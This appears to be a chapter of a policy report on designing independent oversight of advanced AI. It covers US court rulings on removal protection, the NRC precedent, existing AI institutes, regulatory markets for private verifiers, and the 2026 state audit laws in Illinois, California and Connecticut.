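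| The agency makes no big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Disputed since the bond purchases | Not met if it also rules on jobs, surveillance or weapons |

A general AI regulator would not meet several of these conditions, but one with a narrow job might meet them. Debelle and Fischer distinguish between choosing a goal and choosing how to reach it. Congress could choose the goal, for example by banning the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The authority would decide only how to test for this and whether a particular model passes. Congress would still decide questions about jobs and surveillance.

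An AI authority could also borrow Lohmann's idea of an override that is deliberately burdensome to use. A president might be able to release a blocked model in an emergency, but only by publishing signed reasons and winning a vote in Congress within 30 days. A president would probably accept those conditions in a war, but would find it embarrassing to go through them to help a donor. FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence* suggests a related arrangement in which the Fed could exceed fixed limits temporarily but would need Congress's approval to continue exceeding them.

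Katz and Miran share many of Tucker's concerns but doubt that politicians and voters will soon agree on narrow mandates. The Fed's history partly supports their doubt, because the Fed gained new responsibilities after the 2008 crisis. Congress could likewise expand the mandate of an AI authority with a good reputation by assigning it disputes over copyright or chatbots for children, which have little to do with its original task.

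### Proposals for a central bank for AI

So far the idea has not been worked out in much detail. Marketplace's *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023), a note for a radio programme, suggests that AI regulators could draw on shared expertise to respond to a crisis, as central banks do, but does not specify what powers they would have. Caputo's 2024 proposal would give safety staff inside AI companies protections modelled on the Federal Reserve's, but would not create a new public body.

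Lumiere (2026), in an early private draft titled *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, goes further and proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission "one step beyond Federal Reserve independence". According to a summary in Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, the commission would certify frontier models before release, monitor new risks and publish safety assessments. The Senate would confirm its seven members for staggered 14-year terms, and they could be removed only for cause. American law may not allow a new agency this protection as readily as it allows the Fed.

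Once the terms were fully staggered, one seat would open every two years. A president would normally fill two seats in one term and four, a majority, in two. But the president in office at the start would nominate all seven members, so a single administration could shape the commission's decisions for years. Congress could reduce this risk by reserving some seats for each party, as it does at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor.

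According to the summary, the commission would also fund itself, which is easier for a central bank. The Fed earns interest on the bonds it owns, whereas an AI commission would probably have to charge developers. If it charged for each model it certified, it would lose the fee whenever it refused certification. A yearly fee based on a developer's computing power would avoid this, though the commission would still depend on an industry with only a few large companies.

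The proposals with the most support in Washington in 2026 are modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision, rather than on a central bank. Lawfare reports that Google, Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all backed versions of this model.

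## An independent AI agency, and the limits the law now sets

In 2023, the leading idea in Washington was a public agency that would license the most capable AI models. Its commissioners would serve fixed terms, and the president could not dismiss them at will. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give this protection to the heads of an ordinary regulatory agency. Congress could still create a licensing agency for AI, but every president would control it.

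### Licences for large models

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. It would require companies developing advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and conflict-of-interest rules would limit staff moving between it and the industry.

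At present a developer may release a model unless an official finds a legal reason to stop it. The framework's licence would have put the burden on the developer to show in advance that it was prepared. A possible drawback, based on Stigler's theory of capture, is that a large company can pay for a licence more easily than a small rival, and a large company's chief executive asked for the agency.

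The framework included no procedure for appointing or removing the body's leaders. In American practice, though, an "independent" agency usually meant a commission whose members were protected from removal without cause, as the Federal Reserve's governors are. Lumiere's proposed AI commission follows the same pattern.

Hawley and Blumenthal had moved away from an independent body before the Court ruled. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model outside it. The department is a practical choice because it has laboratories that can handle nuclear secrets. But the president can dismiss the energy secretary for any reason, including for delaying a donor's model.

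### The rule from 1935

American legal protection for officials against removal by the president grew out of a dispute at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one of them, the conservative William Humphrey, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

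In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the commission mostly helped Congress by investigating and the courts by judging cases, so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress then created dozens of similar agencies, including ones for labour disputes, dangerous products and nuclear reactors.

Humphrey himself was a poor example of an independent official. He seems to have got the job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, according to Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), perhaps helped by his ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had given bad publicity. Removal protection makes it harder to dismiss officials for doing their job honestly, but it also protects those who favour an industry.

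### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that because the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone, the president must be able to remove the people who do it for him. Roberts relied on a debate in the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. In his view, the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and sues in federal court.

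An AI licensing agency would do much the same. It would write safety rules, decide who gets a licence and penalise developers who broke them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision probably reaches other commissions with similar powers. Wilf-Townsend therefore considers an independent federal AI agency no longer an option, and would give some of the work to private auditors, whom a president cannot dismiss.

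Roberts also argued that presidential control makes an agency accountable to voters, who know whom to blame for its mistakes and can vote that person out. He added that an agency protected from the president is still exposed to Congress, and cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. That warning is fair for AI, since the developers' super PACs spend their money on congressional races. And if a protected commission wrongly held back a useful medical model for two years, voters would have no direct way to replace its members.

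Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president and leaves Congress free to set limits. More than a dozen presidents had accepted such limits. She also wrote that some decisions should rest on expertise and the public good, not on political favours or grudges. She conceded that independent agencies had never been free of presidential influence, because presidents usually choose the chair and can put pressure on the budget.

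The majority's point about blame is stronger for broad policy, such as how much risk the country should accept from AI, than for a decision about one company. Voters will seldom hear about a favour to a single developer, and those who dislike it must weigh it against the president's record on everything else, including prices and wars. Removal protection was most useful in these small, obscure cases.

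Sotomayor also showed that other safeguards depended on that protection. Many commissions may have no more than a bare majority of members from one party, but a president can defeat that rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC. Without the protection, a fixed term sets only the maximum time a member can serve. So the party balance and staggered terms in proposals for an AI commission would now do little to restrain a president determined to control it.

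### An agency that Congress could not take back

If Congress wrote removal protection into an AI law anyway and the law were challenged, the president would likely gain full control over a licensing power that Congress had intended for independent experts. In earlier cases, the Court struck out only the removal clause and left the rest of the agency in place.

Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried that Congress would struggle to take back powers it had given the president. Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto any attempt to take it back. Overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Members of Congress who create a licensing agency for AI must therefore expect that a future president they distrust will use it.

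He also pointed out that powers spread across several agencies become more dangerous when one person directs them all. A company that survives one agency's investigation may not survive a second agency's new rule and a third agency's prosecution. Anthropic faced something like this in 2026, when the Defense Department excluded it from contracts and the Commerce Department later took its best models off the market. A licensing agency under the same president would have added a third and stronger form of pressure, because the company could not have released its next model without a licence.

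The ruling limits only what Congress can do to a president, so a state could still protect the members of its own AI commission if the state's constitution allowed it. Roberts left open whether the ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information, as long as they exercise no executive power.

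### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the Fed. It was the first attempt to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

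The Court held, by five votes to four, that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. A post from the president saying that she "must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement. The majority also upheld the law that protects Fed governors from dismissal without cause, because the Fed continues a tradition that began with the First Bank of the United States in 1791. The founders kept that bank out of the president's control because even a suspicion of political interference could destroy trust in its money.

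The protection is somewhat uncertain. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that the majority did not define what counts as cause, although it did require something substantial. Trump may try again to dismiss Cook if he follows the procedure. The coalition behind the two decisions was also thin, since only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

Supporters of an AI authority might hope to use this exception by placing the authority inside the Fed. That is unlikely to work, because the majority in *Cook* declined, in a footnote, to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Testing whether a model can help make a virus is unrelated to monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says it is not even settled how much executive power the Fed itself may exercise while its governors have this protection.

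Sotomayor asked why the founders' reasoning should apply only to money. Public trust in an AI safety test could also collapse if people suspected a president had arranged the result. But the exception depends on history as well as need, and no eighteenth-century institution resembles an AI regulator.

### What happened to the nuclear regulator

Nuclear power offers the closest American example of an independent safety agency for a powerful technology. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from the reactors' hazards. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. In hearings that began in 1972, some government scientists said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed.

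Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without the NRC's licence. NRC inspectors work full time at the plants, and the agency can shut a reactor down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms with the same removal protection that the FTC had.

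In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and reorganise its staff, as he wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Three weeks later he dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, although *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. The Supreme Court had already begun to allow such dismissals at other agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists emergency rulings that let Trump remove members of the agencies for labour relations, civil service disputes and consumer products.

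Trump had a reasonable complaint about the NRC's results. He noted in his order that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had started commercial operation. High building costs and cheap natural gas explain part of this, but members of both parties thought the agency was too slow, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing. That law shows that elected officials could change the agency's direction without dismissing anyone.

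Some of the NRC's protection from political pressure survived because it did not depend on shielding commissioners from removal. The law requires a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review certain applications and publish its advice. Trump's order cut the committee's staff and duties to the legal minimum but could not abolish it. Similarly, Hegseth halved the Pentagon's testing office but could not repeal the law that created it. Congress can therefore protect an AI regulator better by requiring specific tests and a minimum number of staff to do them than by declaring the regulator independent.

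The split between promotion and safety also survived, and nothing in *Slaughter* prevents Congress from separating the two for AI. This separation has limits, because both halves still answer to the same president. But officials whose only job is safety have less reason to hide a bad result than officials who must also promote the technology.

The procedure for licensing reactors would be too slow for AI models. An 18-month review is short compared with the decades a reactor runs, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in 18 months. An AI regulator would have to either decide on each model within weeks, or license the developer's safety procedures and inspect individual models later.

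### The bodies that already exist

The United States, Britain and the European Union have each assigned a public body to examine advanced AI. None of these bodies has the legal independence that the NRC had before 2025. The table compares those three and the NRC on the five questions.

| | NRC | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
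| Who appoints and removes its leaders? | The president, with the Senate's consent to appointments; probably removable at will since *Slaughter* | The Commerce Department | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The European Commission |
| Who pays for it? | Mostly the companies it licenses, through a budget Congress approves yearly | The Commerce Department | The same department | The EU budget |
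| What is its mandate? | Safety of civilian nuclear power | Testing, standards and American competitiveness | Research on serious AI risks, especially to security | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models, and supporting European AI |
| What information can it demand? | Plant records and access to sites | What developers agree to share | What developers agree to share | Documents and access to models |
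| Do its decisions bind? | Yes | No | No | Yes, when the Commission adopts them |

The American center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology. That September it published an evaluation finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but the center is not the best judge of it because it has a duty to help American companies compete.

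Britain's institute also began in 2023 with "Safety" in its name. The government changed this to "Security" in February 2025 and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was partly one of emphasis, since the institute kept its research on dangerous capabilities. But the government could make it with only a ministerial announcement, because no act of Parliament sets out the institute's purpose. Both bodies are still useful. Their tests can find dangers that a developer missed, and developers have given them access without being legally required to. But when the results become inconvenient, a developer can stop cooperating or a minister can change what is studied.

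The AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

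The office is nevertheless a department of the Commission, with no separate legal existence. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, which protects the office from pressure by any one president or prime minister. But the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, whose government dislikes European rules on technology companies. An official may want to fine an American developer while colleagues are trying to get the United States to reduce a tariff.

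All three AI bodies therefore work for institutions that also promote the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Only the United States has a constitutional bar to full independence. In Britain, the king can remove the head of the National Audit Office only if both houses of Parliament ask him to. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early. Britain and the EU could protect an AI regulator in a similar way.

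### Why Europe delayed its rules

The EU's AI Act also covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies were due to meet most of the Act's duties for these uses from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, six days before that date, moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The second group is mainly AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, whose original deadline was August 2027.

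Supporters of the delay mainly argued that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply, and that the rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that heavy regulation was one reason Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

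The practical argument for delay is stronger than the competitiveness argument, because a company cannot reliably follow instructions that nobody has written. American and Chinese companies have to meet the same rules when they sell in Europe, so the Act does not simply favour them over local rivals. The Act can still hurt small European firms more, because most of their customers are in Europe and they have fewer lawyers. Delay harms people such as a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in early 2027.

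The delay kept the duties on developers of the most capable models, so it was a smaller retreat on catastrophic risk than many headlines implied. Legal independence for the AI Office would not have stopped the delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the national governments had to approve it. That took eight months of public argument, and voters can find out who supported the change. This was a form of elected control, and it left far better records than the Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic, which had 90 minutes to respond.

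### What can still protect an American regulator

Even if an agency's leaders have no protection from removal, Congress can make interference slower, more public and easier to challenge. One option is a separate budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. This kind of funding protects an agency from Congress and its donors but not from a director who wants it to fail, so an AI law would have to make the payments automatic and require the agency to spend them on testing.

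Published reasons help most when a court can examine them. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason, protecting minority voters, was contrived. A president could still dismiss an AI regulator who refused to block a rival's model, but the replacement would need technical reasons for blocking it that a judge could compare with the test results.

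Courts are less useful when an agency is too lenient, because hardly anyone can sue, as with the chip exports. A competing developer might be able to. If a company spent six months making its model pass a test and the agency then excused a rival from it, the company could argue that it had lost business to an unlawful competitor. Such a case would have better odds if Congress named the dangers and the tests in the law. Naming them would also help the law survive if the Supreme Court adopts Gorsuch's view that it should strike down vague grants of power to agencies.

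Duties to report to Congress are easier to ignore. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. Notice gives Congress time to object, but that only helps if enough members want to object.

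A body that works for Congress has the best remaining chance of removal protection. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. A similar office could test AI models and publish the results whatever the president thought of them. But it could not block a release, because an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1986, when it struck down a law under which the GAO head's findings determined budget cuts the president had to carry out.

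Congress could respond to that limit by separating testing from approval. Protected testers would publish what a model can do, and an agency under the president would decide whether to allow the model and explain any disagreement with the testers. The president would keep the decision, as *Slaughter* requires, but could not easily hide the evidence. The testers would still need a legal right to examine models, and Congress would have to enforce that right without giving them a regulator's powers.

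The law must also specify what happens when the agency has too few members to make decisions. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases, and this lasted for most of the year. If an AI law allowed developers to release any model unless the agency objected within 30 days, a president could free every developer from oversight by leaving seats empty. If the law instead banned any release without a licence, empty seats would block all new models, and developers would soon demand that the president fill the seats.

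## Outside auditors and who pays them

Outside auditors appeal to people who want safety checks to survive a change of government, because a president can dismiss the head of an AI agency but not the staff of a private auditing firm. But the companies that auditors examine usually pay them, so auditors may face pressure from clients instead of politicians.

### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains how such a market would work. The government first decides what result it wants, for example that a model should make it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private firms, which work out what tests and precautions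 would achieve that result.

Every AI developer has to sign up with one of these verification firms and meet its requirements. The government considers a developer in good standing if its verifier does, and developers without a verifier face a penalty.

In a regulatory market, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, and private firms compete to find the best ways to measure and reduce it. The proposal responds to two problems. Officials don't know enough to write detailed safety tests, because most of the knowledge is inside the AI companies. But if officials leave the details to those companies, the companies also end up deciding how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield expects competition among the private firms to attract investment and skilled staff that a public agency could not afford.

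One worry is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Hadfield replies that a verifier loses all its customers if the government withdraws its licence. Having several verifiers makes this threat more believable, since developers can use the others if the government closes one.

The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier only if it is likely enough to get caught. Suppose the licence is worth $40 million and the verifier could keep a client worth $10 million by passing a model that should fail. The threat then works only if the verifier thinks the government has a more than 25 percent chance of catching it. Crash statistics would soon expose a lax verifier of self-driving cars, but a model that could help people make biological weapons might cause no attack for years, so the government would have to check the verifier's work itself. Hadfield accepts that the scheme "rests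 entirely on the capacity of government to regulate" the verifiers.

Only a few frontier developers, including Clark's own company, would be customers, so a verifier would depend heavily on each one. A verifier with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Hadfield wants developers to be able to switch verifiers fairly smoothly so that verifiers really compete, but easy switching also helps a developer get away from a strict verifier.

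### What three states passed in 2026

The White House accord is only a voluntary promise to accept auditors, but Illinois, California and Connecticut have put auditors into law.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Large ones, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who approves and removes auditors? | Nobody; the developer hires its own | The state's Government Operations Agency | The Department of Consumer Protection |
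| Who pays? | The developer | The client may, at market rates | The law does not specify |
| What can the auditor see? | All "reasonably necessary" material, under the developer's security rules | What the client agrees to show | What the verifier's own programme requires |
| What follows a failed audit? | A published finding and perhaps a fine | No set penalty for the developer | No verification, or its suspension |
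| What does the company gain? | It complies with the law | Evidence it can use if someone sues | Evidence it can use in some private lawsuits |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026. A photograph of the ceremony in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) has that date, as does *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, and Wilf-Townsend, writing on 31 July, places the signing in that week.

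The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's transparency and safety policy requirements. This largely means checking whether the developer has followed its own published policy, so one with a lax policy could pass easily.

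The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor the full versions of documents it redacted for publication, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention a right to test the model itself.

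The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The state gets the same edited copy, so officials would find it hard to tell whether the developer had removed too much.

A bad audit report does not stop a release. Illinois's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own policy, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies the audit rule covers have about $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. Bad publicity could cost a listed company such as Anthropic far more.

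### California checks the auditors

Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, and California will register auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September 2026. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must join a public register to sell the audits the bill covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. Auditors may not negotiate a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage them from pleasing a future employer.

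SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write the criteria for recognition and the rules for suspending an organisation over failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but their employers would be the verifiers' customers.

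If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court may consider that a verifier hired by the developer audited the model, but the audit does not decide the case. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers much more protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The attorney general would have approved verifiers for three years at a time, and verifiers could have withdrawn a certificate.

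Dropping that presumption was probably wise while nobody knows how good the verifiers will be. If a certificate can defeat a $500 million lawsuit, a developer has a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. But a weak benefit gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit. Compulsory audits avoid this problem because they don't depend on rewarding developers.

### Connecticut lets verifiers propose the standard

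Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030, with up to five verifiers.

The law gives private firms a larger role than Hadfield's description of the pilot suggests. In a statement published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of law, she described the pilot as her idea turned into a working framework, in which the government sets the safety outcomes. Under the law, each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department can reject a weak proposal, and it agrees the scope and minimum standards with each verifier, but it starts from the firm's view of how much risk the public should accept.

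A verified company can use its verification in court only if a private person sues over an injury or property damage of the kind the verifier checked for. The company cannot use it against the state's attorney general, and loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly or misled the verifier. Limiting the benefit to the kinds of harm the verifier checked for is sensible, because passing a test for one danger does not show that a company has guarded against others.

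The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts. It will be able to see by then whether any companies have signed up, but 18 months is far too short to tell whether verification prevents rare disasters.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Large factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new arrangement and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors.

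The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest in the plants where the client did not choose or pay them, so the problem was mainly the system.

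The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports would probably have changed much less without a regulator that could act on them by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show precisely how much each one mattered. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

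### The rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year, 83 percent were later downgraded.

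The agencies' own mistakes explain some of this. Their models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and an agency with no financial conflict could have made the same error. AI auditors could also share a mistaken belief about what their tests can detect, and changing who pays them would not fix that.

The case is still a warning for regulatory markets, because competing for clients did not make the agencies stricter. An important difference is that under Hadfield's scheme, the government would regularly check private regulators' results and could close a bad one. Such oversight would have given the rating agencies a reason to be careful. American regulators did not provide it before 2008, and a 2006 act had barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating how agencies worked out their ratings.

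In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a remedy much like Gujarat's, a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the commission never introduced such a system. A state that wants to assign auditors to AI companies can expect similar resistance from those companies, which now choose their own.

### Which remedies the AI laws adopt

As passed, the three states' laws include none of the main remedies from Gujarat, which were assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat part of their work. Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor that finds serious problems can still lose next year's contract.

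Illinois could adopt central payment with few administrative changes. Large developers already have to share the state's cost of running the Act, so legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge. The state would then pay the auditors with developers' money, without letting developers choose who received it.

Back-checks might be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from hour to hour, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. If that team repeated one test in five, chosen at random, an auditor that falsified ten results would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. But Illinois mostly asks auditors whether a company followed its own policy. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, so a conflicting second opinion would be weaker evidence of cheating than a conflicting pollution reading.

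Random assignment is harder because few people can audit a frontier model, and developers will not want auditors they didn't choose to see their most valuable secrets. A state could address the secrecy concern by checking auditors' security and approving a pool of them in advance. Building up a supply of experienced auditors would take longer, which is a good reason to start paying for their training before Illinois's first audits in 2028.

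### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit is also slow compared with AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could be much faster. It is unclear how much of this access they had provided by early December.

Hadfield points out that outsiders who can only send prompts to a model get an incomplete picture of it. They cannot tell whether a safe answer comes from training or from a filter added on top, and the company may change the model after they have tested it. An evaluator working inside the company could examine the filter and watch for changes. If rivals ever agreed to a pause, evaluators at each company could also report a breach within hours.

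Outside evaluators already depend on developers' goodwill. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, can test some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. According to Hatheway, METR also receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with, while organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access. METR is more than a consultant because it publishes its findings and can damage a company's reputation, but its work would be much harder if developers stopped cooperating.

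Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors are in a stronger position because a power company must admit them and cannot remove them for writing a critical report. An AI company that invites an evaluator can normally withdraw the invitation, unless a contract prevents this.

An evaluator invited in by an AI company can still be fairly independent under the right conditions. The company would have to commit to access for a fixed period, such as two years, and let the evaluator publish its conclusions without approval, apart from removing dangerous technical details. Someone other than the chief executive should choose the evaluator. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already approves some outside reviewers. Money from a foundation or a shared industry fund would also help, because an evaluator that relies on one company's computing credits has a reason to stay on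 good terms with it.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may begin to see things as the staff do, or hope to work there. For this reason, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. AI companies could do the same with evaluators, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

### How well the laws protect auditors from politicians

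Illinois gives politicians the least power over individual auditors, because no official there approves auditors or can withdraw approval. This arrangement also leaves auditors most dependent on their clients.

Connecticut's governor appoints the consumer protection commissioner, who may remove a verifier after finding that its participation "would not be in the public interest". A governor could misuse that clause against a verifier that had failed a friendly company's model. But the commissioner does need some discretion, because a verifier could do harm in ways legislators did not foresee. California's Government Operations Agency also answers to the governor, but SB 813 requires it to write procedures for removing verifiers and lists the failings they must cover, so a verifier that lost its status could at least cite those rules in its defense.

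Wilf-Townsend suggests giving auditors long licences, with a formal process for ending them, so that officials could influence an auditor only occasionally. He does not want auditors to be completely independent, because the public needs some control over such an important industry. He also warns that the Supreme Court may limit how much government power private bodies can hold. This would matter most for a federal law that let auditors decide which models may be sold. The state laws avoid most of that problem because they only have auditors issue a report or a certificate.

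Private auditors would not be fully protected from a president either. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several law firms that had worked for his opponents or on causes he disliked, threatening their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued and won in the trial courts, but nine others made deals and promised about $940 million of free legal work. An auditing firm with large federal contracts could also have to choose between suing and making a deal if it passed a model that the president wanted to block.

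In June 2026, the Commerce Department and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the jailbreak in Fable 5. An independent auditor that had already examined the model could have told the public which account was closer to the truth. But Illinois's law lets a developer require its auditor to keep information confidential, so the auditor might have needed Anthropic's permission to speak. A legislature could fix this by letting auditors answer public claims by the developer or the government about a model they have examined.

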